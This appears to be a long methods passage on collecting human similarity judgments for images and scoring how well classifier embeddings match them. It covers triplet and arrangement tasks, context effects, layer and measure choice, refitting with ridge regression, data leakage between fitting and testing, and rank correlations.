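*Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020) combined a grid with adaptive sampling, in which earlier answers determine the next questions. Its dataset, ImageNet-HSJ, covers the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to check classifiers rather than to train them. Each screen shows an image surrounded by eight others, and the participant picks the most similar one and then the second most similar. The first choice is closer to the central image than seven others are, and the second is closer than six, so each screen gives 13 triplets. People took about 8.3 seconds per screen, and the dataset has 384,277 of these responses from 5,572 people.

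Randomly chosen screens would mostly have been useless. Roads and Love imagine one with a fire engine, a banana, a squid and six other unrelated things, on which people would choose almost arbitrarily. They instead repeated the following cycle:

1. Fit three embeddings to the answers so far.
2. Draw 828 centre images, favouring those whose position in the embeddings is still uncertain.
3. For each of these, assemble 10,000 possible screens from its 500 nearest neighbours, and keep the three that should reduce the uncertainty most.
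4. Add 828 screens with two near neighbours and six images from further away. If an image has ended up in the wrong neighbourhood, people will tend to choose from the six.
5. Collect the answers and start again.

Roads and Love began with one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, choosing the one that a standard classifier labelled correctly with the most confidence, so the first stage left out ambiguous images. The embeddings for these 1,000 images eventually became consistent with each other and stopped changing much. Those for the full 50,000 did not, which is unsurprising because each image had been at the centre of fewer than eight screens on average. The individual answers are still usable, and Roads and Love point out that a comparison based directly on them depends less on whether the embedding has stopped changing.

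These screens contain unusually many comparisons between near neighbours, so a model's score on them does not estimate its score on random screens. The same limitation applies to images selected by classifiers.

### Arranging many images at once

Participants can also use a mouse to arrange images on a screen so that similar ones lie close together. Each placement sets the distance to every image already there. Cichy, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2019), in *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics underlying perceived similarity for real-world objects*, had 20 people arrange 118 photographs of everyday objects this way. The method takes about an hour per person, whereas rating all 6,903 pairs at four seconds each would take over seven hours. An arrangement study can therefore obtain a full similarity matrix from every participant, which lets researchers see how people differ.

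Distances on a flat screen cannot always express the similarities, though the method assumes they can. Three equally different objects fit at the corners of a triangle, but four points on a flat surface cannot all be the same distance from one another. A small slip of the mouse also matters more for images that lie close together. Kriegeskorte and Mur address both problems by having people arrange the whole set first and then smaller groups. A program chooses the groups to include the pairs with the least evidence so far, often images that the person had placed close together. People spread each group over the whole screen, and the program rescales the distances before combining the arrangements.

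Kriegeskorte and Mur tested this method with four people and 12 shapes. The results correlated at 0.85 to 0.89 with those from two methods in which people judge each pair separately. This is encouraging but is weak evidence about photographs of animals. *The spatial arrangement method of measuring similarity can capture high-dimensional, semantic structures* used sets of 20 to 30 words and found a correlation of 0.71 between arrangement distances and pair ratings, although each method's reliability was above 0.9. Noise alone can't explain that gap, so the two methods must have measured partly different things.

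Different similarity tasks probably measure different things for images too. In *What does perceived similarity measure?*, Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025) tested eight similarity tasks, with 100 people doing each. For photographs of natural objects, sorting tasks mainly reflected meaning, choice tasks reflected both meaning and appearance, and tasks that measured response times mainly reflected appearance. If free arrangement mainly reflects meaning, as sorting does, it is a poor choice for ambiguous images, because it encourages people to decide what each animal is and put it with its kind.

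### Ratings or triplets?

Ratings record how similar people find two images. In the invented example from earlier, the doubtful animal scored 4.6 with the clear cat, 4.2 with the clear dog and 0.2 with the truck. A triplet answer records only which of two images is closer to the doubtful animal, so the small difference between the cat and the dog counts the same as the large one between the cat and the truck. Asking many people the same question recovers some of the lost information. If 39 of 40 people choose the cat over the truck but only 22 of 40 choose it over the dog, the difference between the cat and the dog is evidently smaller.

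Triplets are better than ratings at separating near-ties. Someone who would rate both the cat and the dog a 4 may still have a slight preference when asked to choose. Averaging ratings still leaves many ties, because the mean of five ratings from 0 to 6 can take only 31 values. With 4,950 pairs, about 160 share each value on average. But in a forced choice, a person who sees no difference must guess, and the guess looks like any other answer.

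Ratings also imply triplet answers. If images x and y have a higher average rating than x and z, the implied answer is that x is more like y than like z. The 4,950 pairwise averages for 100 images therefore determine the answers to all 485,100 anchored questions, apart from ties, whereas a single triplet answer never gives a rating. Because each pair appears in 196 anchored questions, the implied answers are not independent, and one inaccurate average can reverse many of them.

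For about 100 ambiguous images, a sensible default is to have people rate every pair several times. Direct triplet questions about the closest cases are a useful addition. With thousands of images, rating every pair is impractical, so the realistic options are grids or sampled triplets.

### How the surrounding images change the answer

All these formats place the images in some context, such as the third image in an odd-one-out question or everything else on the screen in an arrangement. *Characterizing the semantic and form-based similarity spaces of the mental lexicon* gives the example of a chicken and a salmon, which may seem very different among winged and aquatic animals. In a set with many edible things, however, the salmon may end up closer to the chicken than to sea creatures the participant would not eat.

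Such effects were among Tversky's objections to treating similarity as distance. Robert Nosofsky's work of 1986, which Born and colleagues summarise, supports the re-weighting reply: distances can match people's judgments very well if each context has its own weights. One simple form of weighted distance is

$$d(x, y) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,(x_k - y_k)^2}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of dimension $k$. Suppose the dimensions are "edible" and "lives in water". The chicken is at (1, 0), the salmon at (1, 1) and a sea horse at (0, 1). With equal weights, the salmon is equally far from the other two. In a set of foods, the weights might be 0.8 for edible and 0.2 for water, which puts the salmon at 0.45 from the chicken and 0.89 from the sea horse. Swapping the weights swaps the distances.

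The reply can explain the example of Korea and China only if the weights also depend on which country comes first. This makes it hard to refute, because weights that can change with every question will fit almost any answers. The model makes testable predictions only if the weights stay the same across many questions in one context.

Born and colleagues (2026) built a model whose similarities change with a context image. They adapted the human judgments in ImageNet-HSJ instead of collecting new ones. The centre image of each screen became the context. They formed triplets from the two images the participant had chosen and one the participant had not, which they counted as the odd one out. In the example with the deer, one participant had picked the dog and the horse-drawn cart as most like the deer, so the canoe became the odd one out. After removing triplets with two or more images of the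 same class, they had 1,255,115 left.

Their model computes the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ as

$$s_{ij|c} = x_i^{\top} A_c\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the images' embeddings, scaled to length 1, and $A_c$ is a matrix of weights that a small network derives from the context image. If $A_c$ leaves the embeddings unchanged, the result is the ordinary cosine. The context raised accuracy on new triplets by about 7 to 10 percentage points in all six networks they tested. In one of them, a version of DINOv2 already adjusted to human judgments, it rose from 59.8% to 68.7%, a relative improvement of 15%.

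This is weaker evidence about human perception than it may seem, because the participants had chosen the images most like the centre one, so the "odd one out" was always an image they found less like the context. A model can identify that image without estimating how alike the other two are. If $A_c = x_c x_c^{\top}$, the similarity becomes $(x_i \cdot x_c)(x_j \cdot x_c)$, which, for positive values, is highest for the two images closest to the context, so the model excludes the third. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen images are more like each other than like the unchosen one. A direct test would ask different groups of people to pick the odd one out among the same three images, with a different context image for each group.

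*Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment* (Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues, 2026) varied the context in which people rated the similarity of medical pathology images and household items. Vision models trained on these judgments performed very differently between contexts, so a benchmark's results may not carry over to another image set.

### What to write down

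The instructions affect how people judge similarity, even for the same images. Besides the 20 people who arranged images freely, Cichy and colleagues had four other groups arrange them by shape, function, colour or background. Free arrangements correlated with arrangements by function at 0.19, while those by colour and by shape correlated at only 0.024. These figures compare individual people's tables, so noise keeps them all low, but the difference is still large. The free group worked in a laboratory and the others worked online, which complicates comparisons with the free group.

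Triplet instructions can steer people in the same way. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used three versions. In one, participants chose the two items most similar "in appearance", with a suggestion to consider size, colour and shape. In another, they judged conceptual similarity, with a suggestion to consider use. In the third, they chose the items people would be likely to find together. THINGS participants received almost no guidance beyond an instruction to focus on the object.

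Participants need a further instruction for ambiguous images. In *From photos to sketches*, participants who did not recognise an object had to rely on their best guess of what it was. If an animal could be a cat or a dog, this encourages each person to pick one and judge the image accordingly, which produces the split ratings that are hard to interpret. Asking about appearance instead should reduce this effect, but it also changes what the test measures.

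The researcher should also record whether participants could see class names. Captioning an ambiguous image "cat" removes the ambiguity it was chosen for and favours classifiers trained on the same label. Participants who have labelled the images may remember their answers, so recruiting other people for the similarity judgments is safer.

Screening rules affect how noisy the remaining answers are. Roads and Love included four check screens in every session of 50 screens, and one of the options on each check was a mirror image of the centre picture. They discarded sessions with an average score below half and gave less weight to those with imperfect scores. This catches people who aren't looking, but not people who look carefully only when the question is easy. Hebart and colleagues removed 14.8% of the answers, mainly using rules about speed and repetitive clicking. The speed rule applied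 only to people who rushed through at least five blocks of 20 questions, so it could not catch anyone who completed fewer than five.

Finally, the record should show how many people answered each question and which answers came from the same person. Asking each question only once lets researchers cover the most questions on a fixed budget, and ImageNet-HSJ has only one answer per screen. But without repeats, researchers can't directly tell how often another person would agree. Hebart and colleagues set aside part of their budget for repeats. They had about 40 different people answer each triplet in a set of 1,000, and also had participants answer the same triplets twice, at least 16 questions apart. People can remember their first answer over such a short gap, so a researcher who wants to separate stable views from guesses should wait longer before asking again.

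## Extracting similarities from a classifier, as it is or after refitting

A classifier does not directly output how similar two images are, so researchers must calculate it from the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for each image. Each layer produces a different list, and two lists can be compared in several ways. The choice of layer and comparison method can change how image pairs rank by similarity, and therefore the score. Researchers must also decide whether to use the numbers as they are or first adjust them to fit human judgments, which is called refitting. Refitting usually raises the score, sometimes a great deal, but the score then reflects the adjustment as well as the original classifier.

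### Choosing a layer

The usual candidates are at the end of the network. The last hidden layer produces the embedding $x$. From it, the final layer computes a score for each class $c$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot x + b_c \qquad\qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $w_c$ is a list of weights the network has learned for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a learned constant. A CIFAR-10 classifier might have 512 numbers in its embedding, but it has only ten logits and ten probabilities.

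The exponentials in the softmax flatten most of the structure in the logits. This counts against using class probabilities for ambiguous images, even though they seem a natural choice because they have the same form as soft labels. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are (9, 4, 0) for a clear cat, (4, 9, 0) for a clear dog and (0, 0, 9) for a truck. The cosine between the cat and the dog is 0.74 from the logits but 0.01 from the probabilities. The cosine between the cat and the truck is 0 from the logits and 0.0002 from the probabilities. The cat is still closer to the dog than to the truck, but in a set of 100 images that a classifier labels confidently, the order of thousands of pairs would depend on differences between tiny probabilities. A rank correlation gives these differences as much weight as any others.

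Adding 10 to every logit of an image leaves its probabilities unchanged, so a loss computed from the probabilities doesn't determine this constant. But adding it changes the cosine between logits, which rises from 0.74 to 0.96 for the cat and the dog. Pearson correlation is unaffected because it subtracts each list's average before comparing.

The evidence on which layer best matches people's similarity judgments depends on whether the researcher refits. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, tested every layer of AlexNet, an early deep classifier, after refitting. The match improved with depth, peaked at the last hidden layer in all six image sets, and then declined towards the class probabilities.

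Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compared how well the last hidden layer and the logits of many networks matched people's odd-one-out answers in THINGS. After refitting, the last hidden layer nearly always matched better, as in AlexNet. Without refitting, the result depended on the training objective, the quantity minimised in training. The logits consistently matched better in networks trained with plain softmax cross-entropy, the standard objective for classifiers, while the last hidden layer was often better in networks trained with other objectives.

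The training objective also affected how well the networks matched people. Without refitting, a ResNet-50 trained with the standard objective chose the same odd one out as people 50.9% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%. The same design reached 52.8% with an objective based on cosines, but only 45.8% with label smoothing. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes, so it produces a crude kind of soft label.

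If the softness of the labels affects which layer matches people best, comparing label sources at one fixed layer may favour one source for that reason alone. It is safer to report both the last hidden layer and the logits for every classifier.

Choosing the layer that scores best on the test images inflates the score, because some layers do well by luck. The inflation grows with the number of layers tried, so it should be small for Muttenthaler and colleagues, who took the better of two layers for supervised ImageNet models. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, compared networks that differed only in how many classes their training labels distinguished. They avoided the inflation by choosing each network's layer on one set of images and computing its score on another. For the human similarity data, the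 two sets had no kinds of object in common.

### Choosing a measure and normalising

The simplest measure is the inner product, which multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. It grows with the length of the vectors, so an image can score as more similar to another image than to itself. For example, the inner product of (1, 0) with itself is 1, but with (3, 3) it is 3. The cosine divides the inner product by both lengths, which removes this effect.

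If every embedding is first scaled to length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine put the pairs in the same order, because

$$d(x, y)^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,x \cdot y = 2 - 2\cos(x, y)$$

The choice between cosine similarity and Euclidean distance therefore matters only if the lengths carry information, which they can in a classifier. Doubling an embedding doubles every $w_c \cdot x$, which widens the gaps between the logits and makes the classifier more confident. The embedding of a faint picture of a cat might point the same way as that of a clear one but be half as long. Cosine similarity would treat the two as identical, while Euclidean distance would separate them.

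In practice, the choice of measure seems to matter less than this suggests. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that cosine similarity nearly always did at least as well as the inner product. Peterson and colleagues used the inner product and got essentially identical results with Euclidean distance.

Peterson and colleagues had first z-scored each feature, subtracting its average over all images and dividing by its standard deviation. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, object to the subtraction because it changes the angles between embeddings, which the classifier uses to compute its probabilities. An example with three images shows how much the angles can change. Their embeddings are A = (10, 1), B = (10, 4) and C = (5, 0.5).

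| Cosine between | As they are | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| **A and C** | 1.00 | –0.66 |

Image A is closest to C before the subtraction and closest to B after it. Subtracting can still be useful, because in many networks no feature can be negative, so all the embeddings point in broadly similar directions and their cosines cluster near 1. But the averages depend on which images are in the set, so adding a few trucks can change the cosine between a cat and a dog. Euclidean distance doesn't have this problem, since subtracting the same vector from two embeddings leaves the distance between them unchanged. Researchers who use cosines can keep them stable by computing the averages once, from a large collection such as the training images.

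Together, the choice of layer and similarity measure can have a large effect. Muttenthaler and colleagues report an odd-one-out accuracy of 51.7% for the network NASNet-Large, using the cosine and the better of the last two layers. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, report 38.0% for a network of the same design, using the inner product and the last hidden layer. The two teams probably used differently trained copies, so layer and measure may not explain the whole gap. For SwAV, a network trained without labels, both teams used the same kind of layer, and their figures are much closer, at 42.3% and 41.2%.

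### Reweighting the features

All the measures so far treat every feature as equally important. *frrsa*, a software package for comparing similarity matrices, comes with a warning that doing so may underestimate how well two systems correspond. A network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object has many features that hardly matter when people compare vegetables, and these features add noise to its similarities. Fitting a separate weight for each feature to human judgments can correct this. These weights play the same role as those in the chicken and salmon example, but there may be thousands of them.

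Peterson and colleagues wrote the unweighted similarities as a matrix product. If $F$ is a table with a row for each image and a column for each feature, then

$$S = F F^{\top}, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$, and $f_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ for image $i$. Reweighting inserts a diagonal matrix $W$, which has one weight $w_k$ per feature and zeros everywhere else:

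$$S = F W F^{\top}, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

This makes finding the weights an ordinary regression problem. Each pair of images is a data point, the human rating is the value to predict, and the products $f_{ik} f_{jk}$ are the predictors. With thousands of weights, a plain regression would fit the noise in the ratings, so Peterson and colleagues used ridge regression, which also penalises large weights:

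$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{i<j} \Big( s^{\text{human}}_{ij} - \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k w_k^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights smaller. The *frrsa* package uses the same kind of penalty for the general method that Kaniuth and Hebart (2022) call *feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*.

Peterson and colleagues tested their method on six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Ten different people rated the similarity of each of the 7,140 pairs in a set from 0 to 10. Across the six sets, more than 1,200 participants gave 428,400 ratings. They were paid two cents for every four ratings, or about $2,100 in total.

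Peterson and colleagues then took embeddings from four classifiers trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet). VGG, which has 4,096 features in its last hidden layer, predicted the ratings best in every set. The table gives the share of the variance in people's average ratings that VGG explained ($R^2$, the square of the correlation for the unweighted embedding).

| Image set | As it is | Reweighted, new images | Reweighted, new pairs | Human reliability |
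|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Animals** | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| **Automobiles** | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| **Mixed** | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| **Vegetables** | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| **Fruits** | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| **Furniture** | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Reweighting nearly doubled the average, from 0.37 to 0.68. The unweighted VGG embedding also lacked the clear clusters of animals that appear in people's ratings, and reweighting restored them almost entirely. But most of the increase in the average depends on how Peterson and colleagues split the data between fitting and testing.

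### Why new pairs are not enough

Cross-validation is the standard protection against overfitting. The researcher divides the data into several parts, called folds, fits the weights on all but one, tests them on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been tested. In their main analysis, Peterson and colleagues divided the pairs of images into six folds, so the images in each test pair also appeared in other pairs used to fit the weights.

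Suppose a test pair consists of an armchair and a stool. The fitting data include about 98 of the armchair's other 118 pairs, and about as many of the stool's. With 4,096 weights, the regression can use features peculiar to these two photographs to reproduce how people rated each one against the rest. If people found both similar to the same dozen chairs, the missing rating is easy to guess. This doesn't help predict ratings for an armchair outside the set.

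To prevent this leak, the researcher has to split the images instead of the pairs. If 120 images are split into six groups of 20, the researcher fits the weights in each round on the 4,950 pairs among 100 images and tests them on the 190 pairs among the other 20. The 2,000 pairs that combine one of the 100 images with one of the 20 are not used in that round.

Peterson and colleagues ran a control in which no image appeared in both the fitting and the test data. The average $R^2$ fell from 0.68 to 0.49, so about 60% of the gain from reweighting disappeared. For furniture, $R^2$ fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and for automobiles the gain shrank from 0.28 to 0.07. A little of this drop may come from having fewer pairs to fit. Images shared between the fitting and test data would also explain why the scores on new pairs for furniture and the mixed set are slightly above the human reliability, although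 the scores and reliabilities may not be on exactly the same scale.

Another of their checks, shuffling the predictors, could not have revealed the leak. The regression then explained less than 1% of the variance, which shows that the method wasn't fitting pure noise. But shuffling also breaks the link between an image and its features, and the leak depends on that link.

The part of the gain that survives seems real. In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues applied the fitted weights to 120 new images of each kind and used a program to divide the images into two, three or four groups by similarity. Participants then learned by trial and error which image belonged to which group. They did better with groups based on the reweighted similarities than with groups based on the original ones. The 2,880 participants knew nothing about the weights, so this is independent evidence that reweighting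 brought the network's similarities closer to people's.

Later studies often divide the images between fitting and testing. *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (2022), which computes similarity from descriptions of images, uses six folds of images. Muttenthaler and colleagues divided the THINGS objects, with two thirds for fitting and the rest for testing, and kept only triplets whose three images were in the same set. A random triplet falls entirely in the fitting set with probability 8/27 and entirely in the test set with probability 1/27, so they discarded two thirds of the original 1.46 million triplets. That left about 433,000 for fitting and 54,000 for testing.

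### Weights from one kind of image on another

Even weights that work for new animals may not work for furniture. Peterson and colleagues applied the weights from each of their six sets to the other five, and all 30 combinations did worse than no reweighting. Weights fitted to animals explained 2% of the variance for furniture, compared with 19% for the original embedding. This makes sense because a set of animals provides information about only a few of the features, which leaves the other weights largely arbitrary.

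Fitting a single set of weights to all six image sets together raised the variance explained from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues also report that weights fitted to any five sets predicted the sixth about as well, with $R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.63. But the individual figures are puzzling. The value for fruits is 0.63, although weights fitted to fruits alone reached only 0.53 and human reliability was 0.57. Animals, the easiest set in every other analysis, have the lowest value. This pattern would make sense if each figure described the five sets used for fitting rather than the one left out. Until someone repeats the analysis, these figures are weak evidence that the weights transfer to a new kind of image.

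Muttenthaler and colleagues provide better evidence that refitting can generalise. They fitted their networks to odd-one-out answers about the very varied objects in THINGS, then tested them on two other collections in which people had arranged photographs on a screen. The match with people improved substantially on both. However, refitting seems to need data that cover the range of images in the test.

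### Fitting a full linear map

A diagonal $W$ can only stretch or shrink individual features. Attarian and colleagues argue that this is an odd restriction, because the features are arbitrary. If all the embeddings were rotated and the final layer adjusted to compensate, the classifier's outputs would stay the same, but each feature would be a mixture of the old ones, and stretching it would have a different effect. The argument is weaker for networks such as VGG that set each feature's negative values to zero, since that step treats the original features differently from mixtures of them. Even so, the properties people care about need not correspond to single features.

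A full matrix can mix features as well as stretch them. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted one to odd-one-out answers. The map turns each embedding $x_i$ into $W x_i$, and the similarity of two images is the inner product of the results:

$$S_{ij} = (W x_i)^{\top} (W x_j)$$

A softmax over the three pairs in a triplet then gives the probability that a person finds images $i$ and $j$ the most similar and so excludes $k$:

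$$p(\text{exclude } k) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities of exclusion are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The computer adjusts $W$ to make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible, again with a penalty to limit overfitting:

$$\min_{W} \; -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=1}^{n} \log p(\text{answer}_s) + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

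This penalty pulls $W$ towards zero, where all similarities are equal and predictions are at chance. Avitan and Golan instead penalise the distance between $W$ and the nearest multiple of the identity matrix, so a strong penalty restores the original embedding. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the two penalties gave equally accurate predictions, but the second is safer when human data are scarce.

Fitting a full matrix improves predictions considerably. Attarian and colleagues used 112,784 triplet comparisons of 208 bird photographs from 16 species. VGG's original embedding predicted 67.8% of people's choices, the method of Peterson and colleagues 78.0%, and the best full matrix 90.3%. That matrix improved predictions partly by allowing the similarity of X to Y to differ from that of Y to X, as in the example of Korea and China. It had more free parameters than there were triplets to fit, up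 to 185 times as many.

The 90.3% is a score for new triplets of familiar birds, so it has the same weakness as the scores for new pairs of furniture. Attarian and colleagues also tested the matrices on new images. All the matrices did worse, but their order stayed the same, with the more flexible ones ahead.

### Better predictions, harder comparisons

Dividing the data by image shows whether a refitted model predicts people's judgments of new images. A different question is whether the model that predicts best is also the one that was most like people to begin with. Avitan and Golan tested this by simulation, using artificial answers for which they knew the correct model. They proceeded as follows:

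1. They fitted a full linear map for each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million THINGS answers.
2. They adjusted the randomness of each fitted network's choices to match that of people. In the THINGS data, a participant agrees with the majority of the others 67.8% of the time.
3. They chose one network and drew artificial odd-one-out answers from its probabilities.
4. They fitted all 20 networks to these answers from scratch, each with its own new map, and scored them on images that had not been used for fitting.
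5. They checked whether the network that had produced the answers came first.

They repeated steps 3 to 5 for every network with 30 random samples of images, which gives 600 simulations for each dataset size. Guessing would find the right network 5% of the time. The success rate stayed below 20% with a few thousand triplets for fitting, below 50% with 100,000, and below 80% even with 4.2 million.

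Four of the 20 networks ranked below second place on average even when they had produced the answers themselves, so the failures were not all close seconds ruled out by the strict criterion of coming first. In a larger test with 30 networks, Avitan and Golan checked only whether the winner had the same type of training (with class labels, without labels, or with captions) as the network that had produced the answers. It did less than 75% of the time.

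Refitting pushes all the networks towards the same target, which affects how well they predict real human answers.

| Network | As it is | Diagonal matrix | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ViT-L/16** | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| **CLIP ResNet-50** | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| **VGG19** | 46.8% | 52.1% | 55.7% |
| **DINOv2** | 41.3% | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| **Inception-ResNet-v2** | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |

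The gap between the best and worst of the 20 networks shrank from 16.8 percentage points to 8.9, while the answers stayed as noisy as before. ViT-L/16 lost its six-point lead over CLIP ResNet-50, and VGG19 fell behind DINOv2.

The errors were also systematic. CLIP ResNet-50 was often the best predictor of answers that another network had produced. Refitting had changed CLIP ResNet-50's similarities the least, because they were already fairly human-like. The networks that refitting had changed most were the hardest to recover. This may be because the artificial answers from such a network mainly reflect its fitted map, not its original embedding. To predict them, the network has to relearn that large correction from noisy answers, and a network that starts closer to the target has less to learn.

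Differences in the number of features did not explain the failures, since reducing every network to 500 features did not help. Restricting the map helped but made predictions less accurate. Avitan and Golan describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and the ability to tell models apart.

Their exact percentages apply only to these 20 networks and this task. Real comparisons are harder in one respect, because none of the candidates is the true model of human perception. But Avitan and Golan acknowledge good reasons to refit. Even a network that processes images much as people do is unlikely to weigh every feature the same way, and people differ from one another.

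### Predicting similarity through 49 dimensions

A more constrained kind of refitting uses dimensions that people can interpret. Researchers had fitted a 49-dimensional embedding to the first 1.46 million THINGS answers, and many of its dimensions have an obvious meaning, such as being an animal. The newer method uses ridge regression to predict an image's value on each dimension from a network's features, then computes similarities from these predicted values in the same way as for the THINGS similarity matrix.

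For two sets of 48 varied objects, one made up entirely of kinds of object not in THINGS, the best single networks' predictions correlated with human similarities at up to about 0.86. Averaging several networks raised this to about 0.90. These tests used only new images, so the leak that inflated the earlier results did not affect them.

The method did poorly on the single-category sets of Peterson and colleagues, where no network's correlation exceeded about 0.54. This is probably because people who exclude an ambulance from a set with an aardvark and a beaver reveal little about how they compare the two animals. A test built on images that could be cats or dogs needs these finer distinctions, so the method is more useful as a substitute for collecting human ratings of varied objects than as a way to score a classifier on ambiguous images.

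### When to refit

Refitting is worthwhile for predicting people's judgments of new images, for instance to choose stimuli for an experiment. It also helps to show whether a classifier's features contain the information that people use, even if the classifier gives it little weight. In both cases the researcher should divide the data by image and fit on images that resemble those in the test.

To find out how training shaped a classifier, it is better to use its embedding without refitting, especially when comparing label sources. Classifiers with the same design and training photographs probably have more in common than the 20 networks of Avitan and Golan, so there is less difference to detect, and refitting could remove much of it. Refitting would also require separate weights for each classifier, because the features of separately trained networks don't correspond. A difference between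 the refitted scores could then come from the labels or from chance differences in how well the weights were fitted.

A typical set of 100 ambiguous images is also too small for much fitting. With 512 features, a diagonal matrix has 512 weights and a full one has 262,144, but there are only 4,950 average ratings, one per pair of images. If the images are divided into five groups of 20 and each group is held out in turn, each fit uses 3,160 pairs, and only 950 of the 4,950 pairs serve as test pairs.

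A researcher who still wants a refitted score can fit a diagonal matrix, with a penalty that favours equal weights, and report the result beside the original score. If the two scores rank the label sources differently, a simulation like that of Avitan and Golan can help decide which ranking to trust. The researcher generates artificial ratings from one of the classifiers, with as much noise as the real ones, and counts how often each scoring method ranks that classifier first.

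## Scoring the match by rank correlation and by triplets

A researcher can use a single score to express how well a classifier's similarity matrix matches one from people. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau compare how the two matrices rank all the pairs of images by similarity. Triplet agreement and odd-one-out accuracy compare answers to questions about three images at a time. All four scores can come from the same two matrices, and a small example shows how much they can differ.

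The example uses a clear cat (A), an animal that could be a cat or a dog (B), a clear dog (C) and a truck (D), again with invented numbers.

| Pair | People's average rating | People's rank | Classifier's cosine | Classifier's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 4.8 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| **B and C** | 4.2 | 2 | 0.30 | 3 |
| **A and C** | 3.0 | 3 | 0.35 | 2 |
| **B and D** | 0.8 | 4 | 0.10 | 6 |
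| **C and D** | 0.6 | 5 | 0.20 | 4 |
| **A and D** | 0.4 | 6 | 0.15 | 5 |

The classifier gets three comparisons wrong. It places the clear dog closer to the clear cat than to the doubtful animal. The other two errors occur because it ranks the doubtful animal as the least truck-like of the three, while people find it the most truck-like.

### Why only the order counts

The Pearson correlation between the ratings and the cosines is 0.80. Squaring every cosine lowers the correlation to 0.71, although the pairs stay in the same order. Nobody knows which version is on the same scale as people's ratings, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.71 is meaningless. Scores based on order avoid this problem. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) points out that Spearman's correlation depends only on ranks, which stay the same when a scale is stretched without reversing any values.

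The human scale may be uneven too. Roads and Love chose Spearman's correlation because they could not assume a linear relation between a network's similarities and those derived from people. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlation for brain recordings for much the same reason.

Using ranks discards the sizes of the differences, but this seems to do little harm. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, simulated brain recordings from the layers of AlexNet and measured how well various coefficients distinguished the layers. Rank correlations did at least as well as the Pearson correlation. "Whitened" coefficients, which account for correlated errors between matrix entries, did better still. That advantage may not carry over to ratings. In a brain recording,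 one noisy measurement of an image affects all its distances to other images, whereas people who rate pairs separately make a new error each time.

Stretching the similarity scale doesn't change how pairs rank, but switching to a different similarity measure can. On the 1,000-image version of ImageNet-HSJ, Roads and Love found that the network VGG16 matched 57.8% of people's triplet answers with Euclidean distance and 69.6% with cosine. Peterson and colleagues saw a much smaller effect when they switched measures, so both measures are worth checking.

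Averaging the ratings also makes the ranking depend on the spacing of the rating scale again. Suppose two people rate one pair of images 6 and 1, and another pair 4 and 4. The second pair has the higher average, 4 against 3.5, but if each rating is squared before averaging, the first pair has the higher average, 18.5 against 16. The order of the averages is therefore most likely to change with the scale for pairs on which people disagree, which are common in a set of ambiguous images.

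### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation between the two columns of ranks. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. In the example, the squared differences are 0, 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 8. With six pairs, $\rho = 1 - 48/210 = 0.77$.

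Kendall's tau takes two pairs at a time and checks whether both sources put them in the same order. If $C$ comparisons come out the same way (concordant) and $D$ come out opposite ways (discordant), then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Six pairs allow 15 comparisons. The classifier gets 12 right and 3 wrong, so $\tau = (12 - 3)/15 = 0.60$. Both coefficients are 1 for identical orders, –1 for opposite orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Tau is usually closer to zero than rho for the same data, so a tau of 0.60 does not mean worse agreement than a rho of 0.77. Tau is easier to interpret because $(1 + \tau)/2$ is the share of comparisons the classifier gets right, here 80%.

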